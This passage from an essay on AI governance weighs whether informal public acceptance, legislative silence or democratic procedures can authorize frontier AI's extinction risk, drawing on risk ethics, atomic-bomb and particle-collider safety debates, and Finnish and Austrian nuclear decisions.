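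Dickinson defends this default openly. He thinks innovation should proceed "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm," with courts applying old principles such as negligence and fraud to whatever goes wrong. He argues that people judge better once they can see what the problem is, and that requiring approval first favors large companies that can afford the process. It may also block inventions whose benefits nobody has yet organized to defend. He also points to a long record of false alarms about novels, comic books and elevators.

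This is a good argument for most technologies and probably for most uses of AI, but it depends on courts being able to respond to injuries after they happen. A court can make a company pay for a defective elevator, which pushes other manufacturers to build better ones. If an AI system killed everyone, no plaintiff or court would remain, and the prospect of damages would not deter a company that expected to be destroyed along with its victims. Past false alarms are also less reassuring here because some of the people warning about AI are the ones building it, which was not true of comic books.

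Besides requiring a license, another way to deal with the difference in speed is to slow AI development. Lovely quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei himself argues for creating the ability to slow AI progress deliberately, so that safety research can catch up. If that is possible, legislatures could use the extra time too.

### What waiting costs

Delay can also kill people. Amodei told Patel that AI will speed up drug discovery so much that the approval process will get jammed, and some patients would presumably die waiting. Nuclear power offers a past comparison. Parson puts the eventual death toll from Chernobyl at about 4,000, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. To the extent that fear of reactors kept coal plants running, it caused a great many deaths.

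The value of a delay depends on what it achieves. Suppose that postponing a more powerful generation of AI by one year would cause a million deaths because cures arrived later. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000 (1 million ÷ 8 billion). If it would cause ten million deaths, the reduction would have to be more than one in 800. These figures count only people who are alive now. They also assume that somebody uses the year to make AI safer, because otherwise the delay would mostly just postpone the danger.

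A careless developer may also overtake a careful one that waits. This is a serious objection to one company stopping on its own, but a weaker objection to a law, which would bind that company's domestic competitors as well. Foreign competitors would remain, and Amodei worries about authoritarian governments in particular. He told Patel that he wants democracies to have the stronger position when countries negotiate rules for AI. A legislature might find this persuasive and authorize its own companies to go ahead despite the risk. If a company makes the same calculation on the public's behalf, it can explain why it thinks the public should agree, but it still lacks the public's authorization.

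### Deciding before the facts are in

A legislature can act before it fully understands a technology if it makes its decision easy to change. Framework statutes do this by setting aims and limits and leaving the details for later. In March 2020, ministers closed shops and kept people at home in England under a 1984 public health law, not the Coronavirus Act. Parliament had updated the 1984 law in 2008 to give ministers wide powers in an epidemic. This allowed them to act within days, but it also meant that Parliament voted on drastic rules only after they had taken effect.

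International agreements can work similarly. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol while the science of ozone loss was still developing. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) notes that scientific and technical panels regularly assessed the protocol's progress and proposed changes well into the 2010s.

A legislature can also delegate the details to a specialized regulator. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how an American agency could require approval before companies train or release dangerous models, using the licensing of aircraft, drugs and reactors as examples. A drug company must complete several rounds of research and trials before it can sell a medicine, and a reactor's builder has needed a permit to build and then a license to operate. Approval in stages means the regulator doesn't have to foresee everything at the start. The applicant also has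 to supply the evidence, which helps with Collingridge's first problem because the applicant usually knows the most. But Mark and Scher warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI, so Congress would probably have to write a faster one into the law.

Parson favors more delegation of this kind, along with controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. He admits that delegation moves some power from elected bodies to experts and raises questions of democratic legitimacy. It still leaves voters with more control than informal acceptance does, because a legislature can overrule or abolish a regulator.

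A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most provisions of the Coronavirus Act were set to expire after two years, with a vote in the Commons every six months on whether to keep them. Temporary powers can still become permanent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The choice of default matters here too, because companies may resume training when a temporary ban expires, so a deadlocked legislature ends up permitting the activity. Under a temporary license, companies have to stop at expiry unless supporters of the work win a vote to continue.

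A temporary moratorium stops an activity while someone investigates it. Cambridge extended its initial three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work until the council passed its ordinance, about seven months after the pause began. In 2014 the American government stopped paying for experiments that might make certain viruses, including influenza, more dangerous or easier to transmit, and it resumed funding in 2017 under a new system of review. Researchers lost about three years, which matters, but the government could end the pause whenever it liked. A moratorium on private AI development would require a law and would be harder to enforce than a halt in public funding.

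### When the legislature says nothing

Many legislatures have passed no law that permits or forbids training AI models that their developers consider dangerous. In a liberal legal order, people may do what the law does not forbid. A bakery doesn't need parliament's approval to open, and neither does a newspaper that most members of parliament detest. If everything required prior approval, majorities could suppress unpopular activities just by doing nothing. A company that trains a model where no law prohibits it can reasonably say it is exercising the same freedom.

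The usual reply is that drugs, aircraft and reactors need approval because they can kill people who are in no position to protect themselves. These examples show that a free society can require permission for dangerous activities, but not that permission is legally necessary before a law requires it. Until 1938, for example, American companies could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe.

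In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Federal officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it did not. The company's owner said he did not feel that there was "any responsibility on our part." The law had not required a safety test, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was therefore entitled to run the risk.

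Congress had not approved of selling untested medicines either. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before it since 1933, but opponents had held it up. Lawmakers passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act within about eight months of the deaths. Mark and Scher find the same pattern in aviation, where a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration. They argue that a law passed only after a disaster may be too late for AI.

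A legislature's silence is in some ways even harder to interpret than an individual's. A person who says nothing may still have made up her mind, but a legislature has no opinion apart from its votes, and it can fail to vote for reasons unrelated to what most members want. Under the Senate's usual rules, 41 of its 100 members can stop most bills from coming to a final vote, so Congress may stay silent about an activity that a majority in both chambers would like to restrict. It could just as easily stay silent about one that a majority supports. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal bills concerning AI in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, so members had many proposals to consider.

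American courts have decided what congressional silence means mostly in disputes about the powers of the president and federal agencies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power in 1947. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson described a "zone of twilight" in which Congress has neither granted nor denied a power. He wrote that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may sometimes enable a president to act in that zone.

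*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows what it takes for such silence to count as permission. The Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, although no statute specifically authorized this. Presidents had been settling claims against foreign governments since 1799, and Congress knew about the practice and had passed laws to help carry out the settlements. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow. Frontier AI development has no comparable history, and Congress has had only a few years to respond to it.

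The Court has been much stricter with federal agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it considered whether the Environmental Protection Agency could use an old section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The justices said the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" to decide a question of such economic and political importance, even if the wording of the statute could be stretched to cover the plan.

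These cases concern executive power, so they do not mean that an AI company needs clear authorization from Congress. A president or an agency has to find a legal source for its authority, while a private company is free to act unless the law forbids it. But one reason for the rule in *West Virginia* also applies here as a matter of political principle. The Court thought that elected representatives should make decisions of great consequence themselves, and that vague or indirect evidence was not enough to show they had done so. If that is true of the mix of fuels in power stations, it would be odd to infer from a lack of legislation that Congress had accepted a risk of extinction.

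The doctrine makes congressional silence more useful to AI developers. A company can train a more powerful model without a statute, but Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need a new statute to require approval for that training. If Congress does not act, the company remains free to proceed and the agency gains no power to intervene. Some members of Congress may want that result, and voters can hold them responsible for it, but those members have not had to persuade a majority to vote for it.

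## Does the risk of extinction rule out informal acceptance altogether?

Some objections to informal acceptance would lose their force if companies and governments behaved differently. A developer could announce its training runs in advance, for example, and good surveys could find out what quiet people think. According to the categorical thesis, no such improvement would be enough if the activity might kill everyone. Its defenders could argue as follows:

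1. Anyone who exposes other people to a grave risk needs permission from them, or from someone entitled to give it for them.
2. A person who tolerates an activity or buys its products can give permission only for herself.
3. A risk of extinction also falls on non-users, foreigners, children and people not yet born, who have given no permission.
4. None of these people can get out of its way.
5. If the worst happens, nobody will be left to receive compensation or to withdraw their acceptance.
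6. Informal acceptance therefore can't authorize a risk of extinction.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises alone. The fourth and fifth answer the objections that anyone who dislikes a danger can move away from it, or that whoever causes the harm can pay for it later. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Johnson (2016) points out that people who risk an irreversible catastrophe act "at everyone's peril," not just their own.

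The third premise relies on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Wong notes that the Oxford Principles on geoengineering appeal to it. Governments ignore it most of the time. When the American central bank raises interest rates, borrowers in Mexico may pay more, but they have no vote on the decision. Applied strictly, the principle would leave hardly any decision to a single country, which is a good reason to doubt it as a general rule. But it fits extinction better than any other case, because extinction would affect everyone and nobody would have to work out who should have a say.

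Wong also distinguishes between using consent to make a public decision legitimate and using it to justify a risk to the person who bears it. The categorical argument moves from what we owe each person to a claim about public authorization. But a legislature might have the right to permit an activity and still owe an explanation to the people the activity endangers, so the lack of individual permission doesn't automatically make its decision illegitimate.

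### A veto for everyone

The philosopher Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if imposing a risk required the actual agreement of everyone exposed to it, everyone could block everyone else, and the result would be "a society of stalemates." You could stop him from driving in your town because his car might hit you, and he could stop you from heating your house with coal because the smoke might damage his health.

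A weaker rule might let a project go ahead once most people agreed. But the mathematician Häggström (2025) reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because individuals could no longer opt out. Similarly, a surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because most of the ward voted in favor.

Defenders of the categorical thesis can answer that cars and coal stoves don't threaten everyone. But they have to explain why permission matters so much more for extinction, since a driver who kills a pedestrian takes as much from him as extinction would. Hansson's solution suggests an explanation. He starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when something can override that right.

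Hansson rejects the rule that total benefits need only exceed total risks, because it would allow society to sacrifice one person for the convenience of the rest. Requiring each risk to benefit each person would be too strict. Hansson gains nothing when strangers drive in Stockholm, so he could stop them. But if everyone may drive, he gets something in return for the danger. People can also trade different risks. One person may live near a factory whose products he never buys, while someone else lives near the factory that makes what he needs.

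Hansson adds that the arrangement must be fair. Otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. His final rule permits a risk only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

Driving roughly passes this test, but it is less clear whether frontier AI does. A woman with an incurable disease might gain a great deal from it, while a healthy farmer who never uses it would run the same risk of extinction and might get very little. But the farmer might still benefit from cheaper medicine, so the answer depends on how widely people share the gains, which sales figures don't measure. Hansson's rule also doesn't specify who should decide whether a system is equitable, and a company that profits from the system is a poor choice.

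### Losing the right to refuse

Another way to avoid stalemate is to say that some people have lost their right to refuse. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue this in *Earned Consent* about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Critics often say that nobody should do it without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak reply that consent is not absolute, and that others can override a refusal when it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis.

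This argument has some merit. A man who has set fire to his neighbor's house can hardly forbid the fire brigade to cross his lawn. But a small child in a high-emitting country has caused very little warming and would live with the altered climate for longer than most adults. The argument also does not justify overriding a refusal from countries that have emitted little, some of which might suffer if geoengineering changed their rainfall. *Beware the Toll dodgers* (2026) argues for more caution, defending a set of ethical principles for geoengineering against people who would dismiss them.

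The argument doesn't transfer well to AI. People who object to frontier AI are not to blame for cancer or the other problems that AI might solve, whereas the developers are creating the risk that people object to. And even when it is right to override a refusal, the people who refused have still not consented, so somebody needs the authority to override them.

### Häggström's taxi

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Häggström would decline, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

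Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI released the day after the date on the paper. He thinks three differences each give Altman a stronger reason than the driver to hold back: nobody can reliably estimate the risk from an AI model, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

The second difference is more complicated than that, because the possible benefits are also greater. Suppose a passenger expects to live another 40 years. A 1 percent chance of death shortens her expected life by about 146 days, which is far too much to give up for five minutes. But suppose that AI development carries the same 1 percent risk and would otherwise give her ten more years of healthy life. Her expected remaining life would rise from 40 years to 49.5 (0.99 × 50). If she cared only about how long she could expect to live,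 she would take the gamble.

No single release is likely to offer anyone ten extra years, so Häggström may be right about GPT-5. But the taxi analogy does not show that AI development as a whole isn't worth the risk. It is more convincing as an argument for asking the people who would be put at risk. If one passenger were having a heart attack, the jump might be worth the risk, but the driver would still have to ask the other passengers.

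Häggström accepts that Altman can't ask 8 billion people for consent the way a doctor asks a patient. Like Hansson, he thinks individual vetoes would stop the kind of technological progress that has made people richer. But he insists that AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large." Even if nobody died, he argues, their plans would disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society, and it seems unjust to go ahead without asking. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and writes that "at present, we have none of this."

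This is a demanding standard. Elections are rarely decided by one issue, and a candidate who won because of the economy could still claim a mandate for her AI policy. Most democrats would probably accept a law passed by legislators whom people elected for various reasons. Häggström also mentions polls suggesting that a "silent majority" in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, but a poll isn't a public decision, whether it favors caution or AI.

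### People no parliament represents

Taken strictly, the categorical argument rules out democratic authorization as well as informal acceptance. If imposing a risk of extinction requires permission from foreigners, an act of Congress can't authorize it, because only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. Congress also can't ask people who will be born in 2150, and Americans who vote against its members have not personally agreed to what it does.

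Finding a chatbot helpful gives a user no authority to accept risks for her neighbors, whether she lives in Kenya or Ohio. This remains true even though chatbots have users in many countries, which defenders of informal acceptance could cite to argue that it is a more international standard than democratic authorization.

A parliament does better in some respects than customers, who have no role in making decisions on behalf of others. It already makes decisions on behalf of children, and courts can often stop it if it abuses this power. It can also decide to protect future people, although nobody can make it answer to them. It can negotiate treaties with foreign governments, which would leave fewer people unrepresented but would not get everyone's consent.

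### If nobody may authorize it

Some defenders of the categorical thesis might accept that even a parliament can't authorize a risk of extinction. Wong cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent normally can't justify some things, such as slavery. Perhaps no generation has the right to risk the survival of the species, even by a unanimous vote.

This would make the thesis consistent, but it would also change the complaint. If nobody has the right to permit frontier AI development, it hardly matters that the companies didn't ask, and Lovely's demand for a legitimate process in which the public decides whether to build the technology would be pointless.

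A flat prohibition also gives strange results when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a large asteroid has a 10 percent chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and a mission to deflect it has a 1 percent chance of causing the same disaster by mistake but would otherwise remove the danger. Governments should launch the mission. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument for AI, which he thinks might save humanity from other threats. Whether AI resembles the mission is a factual question, but the answer would make no difference under a rule that forbids every action with some risk of extinction.

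The words "however small" are harder to defend. Häggström observes that a person who crosses the street might set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Small events can have such effects: a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He guesses that the chance is greater than one in 10^30, yet nobody thinks crossing the street requires a public vote. Some probabilities must therefore be too small to need authorization.

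### How small is small enough?

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has found a credible way to derive such a limit from a theory of rights, and it seems wrong to set one without considering the activity's benefits.

Häggström considers a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that gives 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." He does not treat this as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

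Hansson's work helps to explain the disagreement. If seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance variation averages out over many accidents. It can't average out over a single possible extinction. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths, but it will actually kill either everybody or nobody.

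The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks expected deaths are still a reasonable guide. People are usually cautious about large losses, which is why they buy insurance. A society that isn't reckless should therefore consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at least as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Anyone who would forbid a project certain to kill 8,000 people should also forbid the gamble.

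Several existing standards could supply a limit, but they lead to very different ones:

- The "asteroid test," which scientists at two particle-physics laboratories discussed, accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts this at about one in a billion (10^-9) per year.
- American nuclear regulators say that a power plant should add less than 0.1 percent to people's background risk of dying from accidents or cancer, according to the forum post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*. The same percentage of the asteroid risk would be 10^-12 per year.
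- British guidelines on radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Killing 6 billion people, the world's population when Kent was writing, is roughly a billion times worse, so he reduces the limit to 10^-15 per year.
- If future people count equally and humanity might last another billion years, Kent's rough estimate is 10^17 lives lost. That lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year.

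The strictest of these limits is ten trillion times lower than the loosest. We can't use physics to choose between them, because the choice depends on whether future people count and whether natural dangers excuse artificial ones. Kent doubts that natural dangers are an excuse. He writes that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy if it pointed out that far more die of natural causes.

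A developer who believes that AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction can't use any of these limits to argue that authorization is unnecessary. Spread over 20 years, 2 percent is about one in 1,000 per year, a million times what the asteroid test allows. A developer who believes the risk is below one in a billion could make that argument, but would need very strong evidence. Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small, and he thinks they have so far failed to do so.

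Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits, and he puts his own at 2 percent. With 8 billion people alive, a 2 percent risk means 160 million expected deaths. He means the risk from AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would first become more likely than not after 35 releases, when the chance of survival would be 0.98^35, or about 49.3 percent.

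The releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the whole approach to AI safety is so flawed that the first release kills everyone, and otherwise no release is dangerous. Then 35 releases carry a total risk of only 2 percent. But later models will probably be more capable, so the risk from each release could rise. To keep the total below 2 percent with 35 independent and equally risky releases, each would have to carry a risk of less than about one in 1,700. No company could ensure this by limiting only its own risk, because the total also depends on its competitors, so someone would have to set a limit for all of them.

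### The bomb that might have burned the sky

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller's calculations suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb, interrupted Arthur Compton's vacation to discuss the danger. According to CNM's *Testing the Bomb*, Compton, a senior physicist on the project, concluded that he would not go ahead if the chance of this was above about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

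Compton gave the figure in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959, and said the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physicists relied on an argument that the reaction could not sustain itself. In their written report, dated 1946, after they had tested the bomb in July 1945, they found this argument convincing but concluded that its complexity and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable."

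An elected government at war ran the project, so the test had some official authority. But the public did not know the bomb existed. Johnson notes that the question about the atmosphere was still secret when Congress passed two major laws on federal agencies in June 1946. Buck's interview apparently caused no controversy when it appeared 14 years after the test, but that silence does not mean Americans had accepted the risk.

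PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that in 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant," his term for the probability that humans will lose control of superintelligence. He estimates it at 90 percent for a highly advanced AI. Publishing these figures would help people judge the risk, provided the figures had a better basis than Compton's. Someone other than the company would still need to decide whether its figure was low enough.

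### The colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new particle collider, readers of *Scientific American* worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might produce strangelets, tiny lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A strangelet with the wrong properties might convert everything it touched into the same form of matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek considered such a disaster "not plausible," but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how his remark caused new alarm.

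Brookhaven's director appointed Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they wrote that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that there was no reason for delay. They may well have been right. But it is reasonable to demand more certainty when the stakes are higher. In Hansson's example, someone who has carefully checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, and still object if a friend points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger.

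The panel also had evidence from the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for billions of years in collisions like those at Brookhaven. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably be gone. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival limited the risk from the collider to about one in 10,000, which the panel called "a comfortable margin of error." That limit is weak, because at that level of risk the Moon would have been hit by about one dangerous strangelet in its history and would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. With 6 billion people alive, the same risk amounts to 600,000 expected deaths.

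After Kent objected, the panel refined its calculation to about one in 100,000, dropped the word "comfortable," and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may have been zero.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz found the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt." They used the rate at which stars explode to derive a much lower limit on the risk of one in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths. They also said that Brookhaven could safely run its collider for 500 million years, but their limit allowed for a high chance of disaster in that time. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

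Brookhaven had more formal permission than AI developers usually have. It belonged to the Department of Energy, which Congress had allowed to regulate the safety of its own research. Johnson reports that a 1990s proposal to give outside regulators this job failed. An opponent of the collider sued in 1999 and 2000, but no court examined whether the risk was acceptable. Judge Richard Posner pointed out that all four panel members either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own work. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider partly because of the panel's first report, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again after the panel revised the report.

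CERN, the European physics laboratory, had a somewhat broader mandate when it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, because its member governments run it jointly. Most of the world's people still had no say. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns," citing data from Brookhaven and the survival of astronomical bodies.

Most people never objected to either collider. They had good reason not to worry, but their silence didn't strengthen the physicists' case. The best defense of the colliders is that similar collisions had occurred in nature for billions of years, and that independent scientists could check this argument for mistakes. AI developers can't point to a similar record, because there is no natural precedent for a machine more capable than its makers.

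Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it. He also thinks policy should follow the majority's view, even if it differs from his own. This seems right, since people who want to run an experiment are badly placed to decide how much danger others should accept.

### A procedure that people can challenge

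If individual vetoes are unworkable and a flat prohibition is too strong, the remaining option is to require a fair procedure. That procedure should take account of everyone at risk, let people challenge the decision before it takes effect, and hold an identifiable person or body responsible for it.

Defenders of informal acceptance could say that a free society already has such a procedure, since critics can speak and voters can replace legislators who ignore them. If people are free to do this and nobody stops the developers, perhaps society has considered the danger and let the work go ahead. This argument is better than one based on the number of chatbot subscriptions, because it relies on the whole political system rather than on what any one person's silence means.

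But being able to object publicly doesn't guarantee that anyone makes a decision. Brookhaven's critics had newspapers and lawyers, and they still could not get a court to rule on the risk. Nobody has to defend the public's supposed judgment that a given chance of extinction is worth taking, whereas a regulator that approves a drug carelessly has to defend its reasons. Silence would also fail most of Simmons's conditions for consent, as it does for a single training run.

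An informal arrangement could come closer if AI companies agreed, without any law, to let an independent panel hear objections from every country and stop the companies' work. But the permission would then come from the panel, and the companies would need some reason to obey a panel they had created.

A narrower version of the categorical thesis therefore seems right. Some chances of extinction are too small to need anyone's permission, but when permission is necessary, public tolerance and sales can't provide it.

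Official bodies don't automatically meet the standard either. *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice* (Francis and Lenzi, 2026) looks to new structures and procedures for governing solar geoengineering research. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* reports that no international body has the authority to approve, regulate or prevent solar geoengineering. If a national parliament authorized a risk to the whole world, most of the people in danger would have had no vote. They would at least know who made the decision, their governments could protest, and a later parliament could reverse it if there was still time.

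## What does democratic authorization look like, and is it enough by itself?

Finland has decided case by case for decades whether to allow nuclear reactors, and few countries have come closer to full democratic authorization. Its *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987) requires any use of nuclear energy to be "in line with the overall good of society." This test covers more than safety, so a perfectly safe reactor could fail it if the country didn't need the electricity.

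### Finland's decision in principle

In Finland, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first ask the government for a decision-in-principle on that particular project. The *Government decision-in-principle of 6 May 2010*, for example, concerns one light water reactor at Olkiluoto with a thermal output of at most 4,600 megawatts.

The government then collects opinions. The nuclear safety authority, STUK, makes a preliminary assessment, and the government can't approve the project if STUK finds reason to think the plant could not be safe. Neighboring towns and members of the public may comment. *Before construction of nuclear facility* explains that the government can approve a project only if the municipality that would host the plant supports it.

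If neither STUK nor the municipality blocks the project, ministers weigh its benefits against its harms and vote on whether it serves the overall good of society. Parliament can then uphold or reverse their approval but can't amend it. The company still needs one license to build the plant and another to run it.

Finland's parliament has used its power to refuse a new reactor. In February 1993 the government backed a fifth reactor by 11 votes to 6 (*Finnish Government reiterates its support for fifth nuclear plant*), but parliament rejected it later that year by 107 to 90 (WISE, *Finnish government approves fifth reactor parliament votes still unclear*). The power company TVO applied for another reactor in November 2000. A resident near Olkiluoto objected and lost in court, and ministers approved the project by 10 to 6 in January 2002 (NS Energy). Parliament agreed by 107 to 92 on May 24,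 2002 (AFP, *Finland Approves First Nuclear Reactor Since Chernobyl*). The environment minister resigned over the decision (Down To Earth, *Row n-gulfs Finland*, 2002).

In May 2001, Finland's parliament approved a permanent underground store for spent nuclear fuel by 159 votes to 3. The council of Eurajoki, the host municipality, had already supported it by 20 to 7. The store has to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years, so nearly everyone it could harm has not been born yet.

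Ministers sometimes refuse projects too. In 2010 they rejected a reactor proposed by the energy company Fortum but approved two others, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Finland approves two new nuclear plants*. Parliament upheld the approvals by 120 to 72 and 121 to 71, according to the Ministry of Employment and the Economy's *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units* (2010). The companies later abandoned both projects.

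These refusals make the approvals more meaningful. When parliament said yes in 2002, it was clear that it could have said no, because it had done so nine years earlier. The procedure wasn't especially slow, taking 18 months from TVO's application to the final vote. TVO expected to start the reactor in about 2009, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland*, but regular operation didn't begin until 2023, and construction caused most of the delay.

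Several social scientists have found that public participation in licensing the waste store had little effect, though *For the overall good of society* (Strauss 2012) observes that foreigners admire Finland for "seemingly consensual decisions" on very controversial projects. A serious accident at Olkiluoto would also endanger Swedes across the Gulf of Bothnia, who can comment on a new reactor's environmental assessment but have no vote.

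### Parliament gives up its vote

On June 17, 2026, Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, passed a new Nuclear Energy Act that removes parliament's power to overturn these decisions. The vote was 126 to 61, with 12 members absent (Eduskunta, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026). The Act is meant to take effect on January 1, 2027, and one of its aims is to speed up nuclear projects (World Nuclear News, *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*).

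The Act, in the Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), keeps the test of society's overall good. The government will apply this test and then send parliament a report. For power plants of up to 50 megawatts of heat in total, a ministry will decide alone. The decision-in-principle will be more general and no longer settle where a plant goes. The host municipality keeps its veto but will use it later, when the company applies for a construction license. The municipality can also block a plant by refusing to zone land for it, according to the economic committee's report, the Eduskunta's *Betänkande EkUB 21/2026 rd* (2026).

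Opponents in the Eduskunta argued that parliament represents the whole of society, so nobody should be able to bypass it when judging society's overall good. They also said the reform mainly served the developers' financial interests. In the Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026), they proposed leaving large reactors to parliament and small ones to the government. Parliament's constitutional committee nevertheless found the new procedure compatible with parliamentary government.

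The new procedure is still democratic authorization, because ministers need parliament's confidence and voters elect parliament, but it is a weaker form. In 1993, members could reject a reactor without bringing down the government. Under the new law, a majority opposed to a reactor would have to change the law or threaten to bring down the ministers who approved it, and few members would do either over a single power plant. Estonia took the opposite approach in June 2026. While considering a nuclear law, members of its parliament added a requirement that parliament approve any decision to build a plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*.

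### A finished reactor that never ran

In Austria, a company had official permission to build a reactor and then lost a public vote on whether to use it. Construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. By 1978 the plant was ready to start, but many Austrians had turned against it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant and expected most voters to agree. His party passed a law to allow the plant to operate and put the law to a referendum.

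On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted against a law that would have allowed the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start operating. The result was 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. In December, parliament banned nuclear power. The plant had cost billions of schillings and never produced any nuclear electricity.

The vote was not only about nuclear safety. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted no to get rid of him. He stayed on and won an election the following year. But the question on the ballot was specific, and both sides accepted the result.

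Protesters against the Zwentendorf plant helped bring about a referendum, which stopped it from opening. They could not have closed the plant themselves, and without the vote it would probably have opened. No one could have predicted the result from the size of the demonstrations, because almost half the voters wanted the plant. Zwentendorf therefore shows that permission to build something doesn't settle whether people will agree to its use, but it doesn't show that informal opposition or acceptance can replace a vote.

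### A lawful scheme that patients did not trust

The English health service had the opposite problem with care.data, a program to copy information from family doctors' records into a national database for planning and research. Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, a public body could require doctors to hand over this information without asking their patients. Patients could opt out, but only if they knew about the program. In January 2014 the health service sent households across England a leaflet that did not mention care.data by name. A BBC poll found that fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it.

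Doctors and privacy campaigners objected to care.data, and newspapers reported that insurers had obtained hospital records under an earlier arrangement. The health service postponed the program in February 2014. More than a million people opted out, and the government closed it in July 2016.

In *The social licence for research*, Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argue that the program had legal authority but lacked a social license. They give three reasons. Its organizers had not given people good enough grounds to trust them. Patients expected their doctors to keep their information confidential, and the program would have changed that relationship. It was also unclear whether the data would serve the public or private companies.

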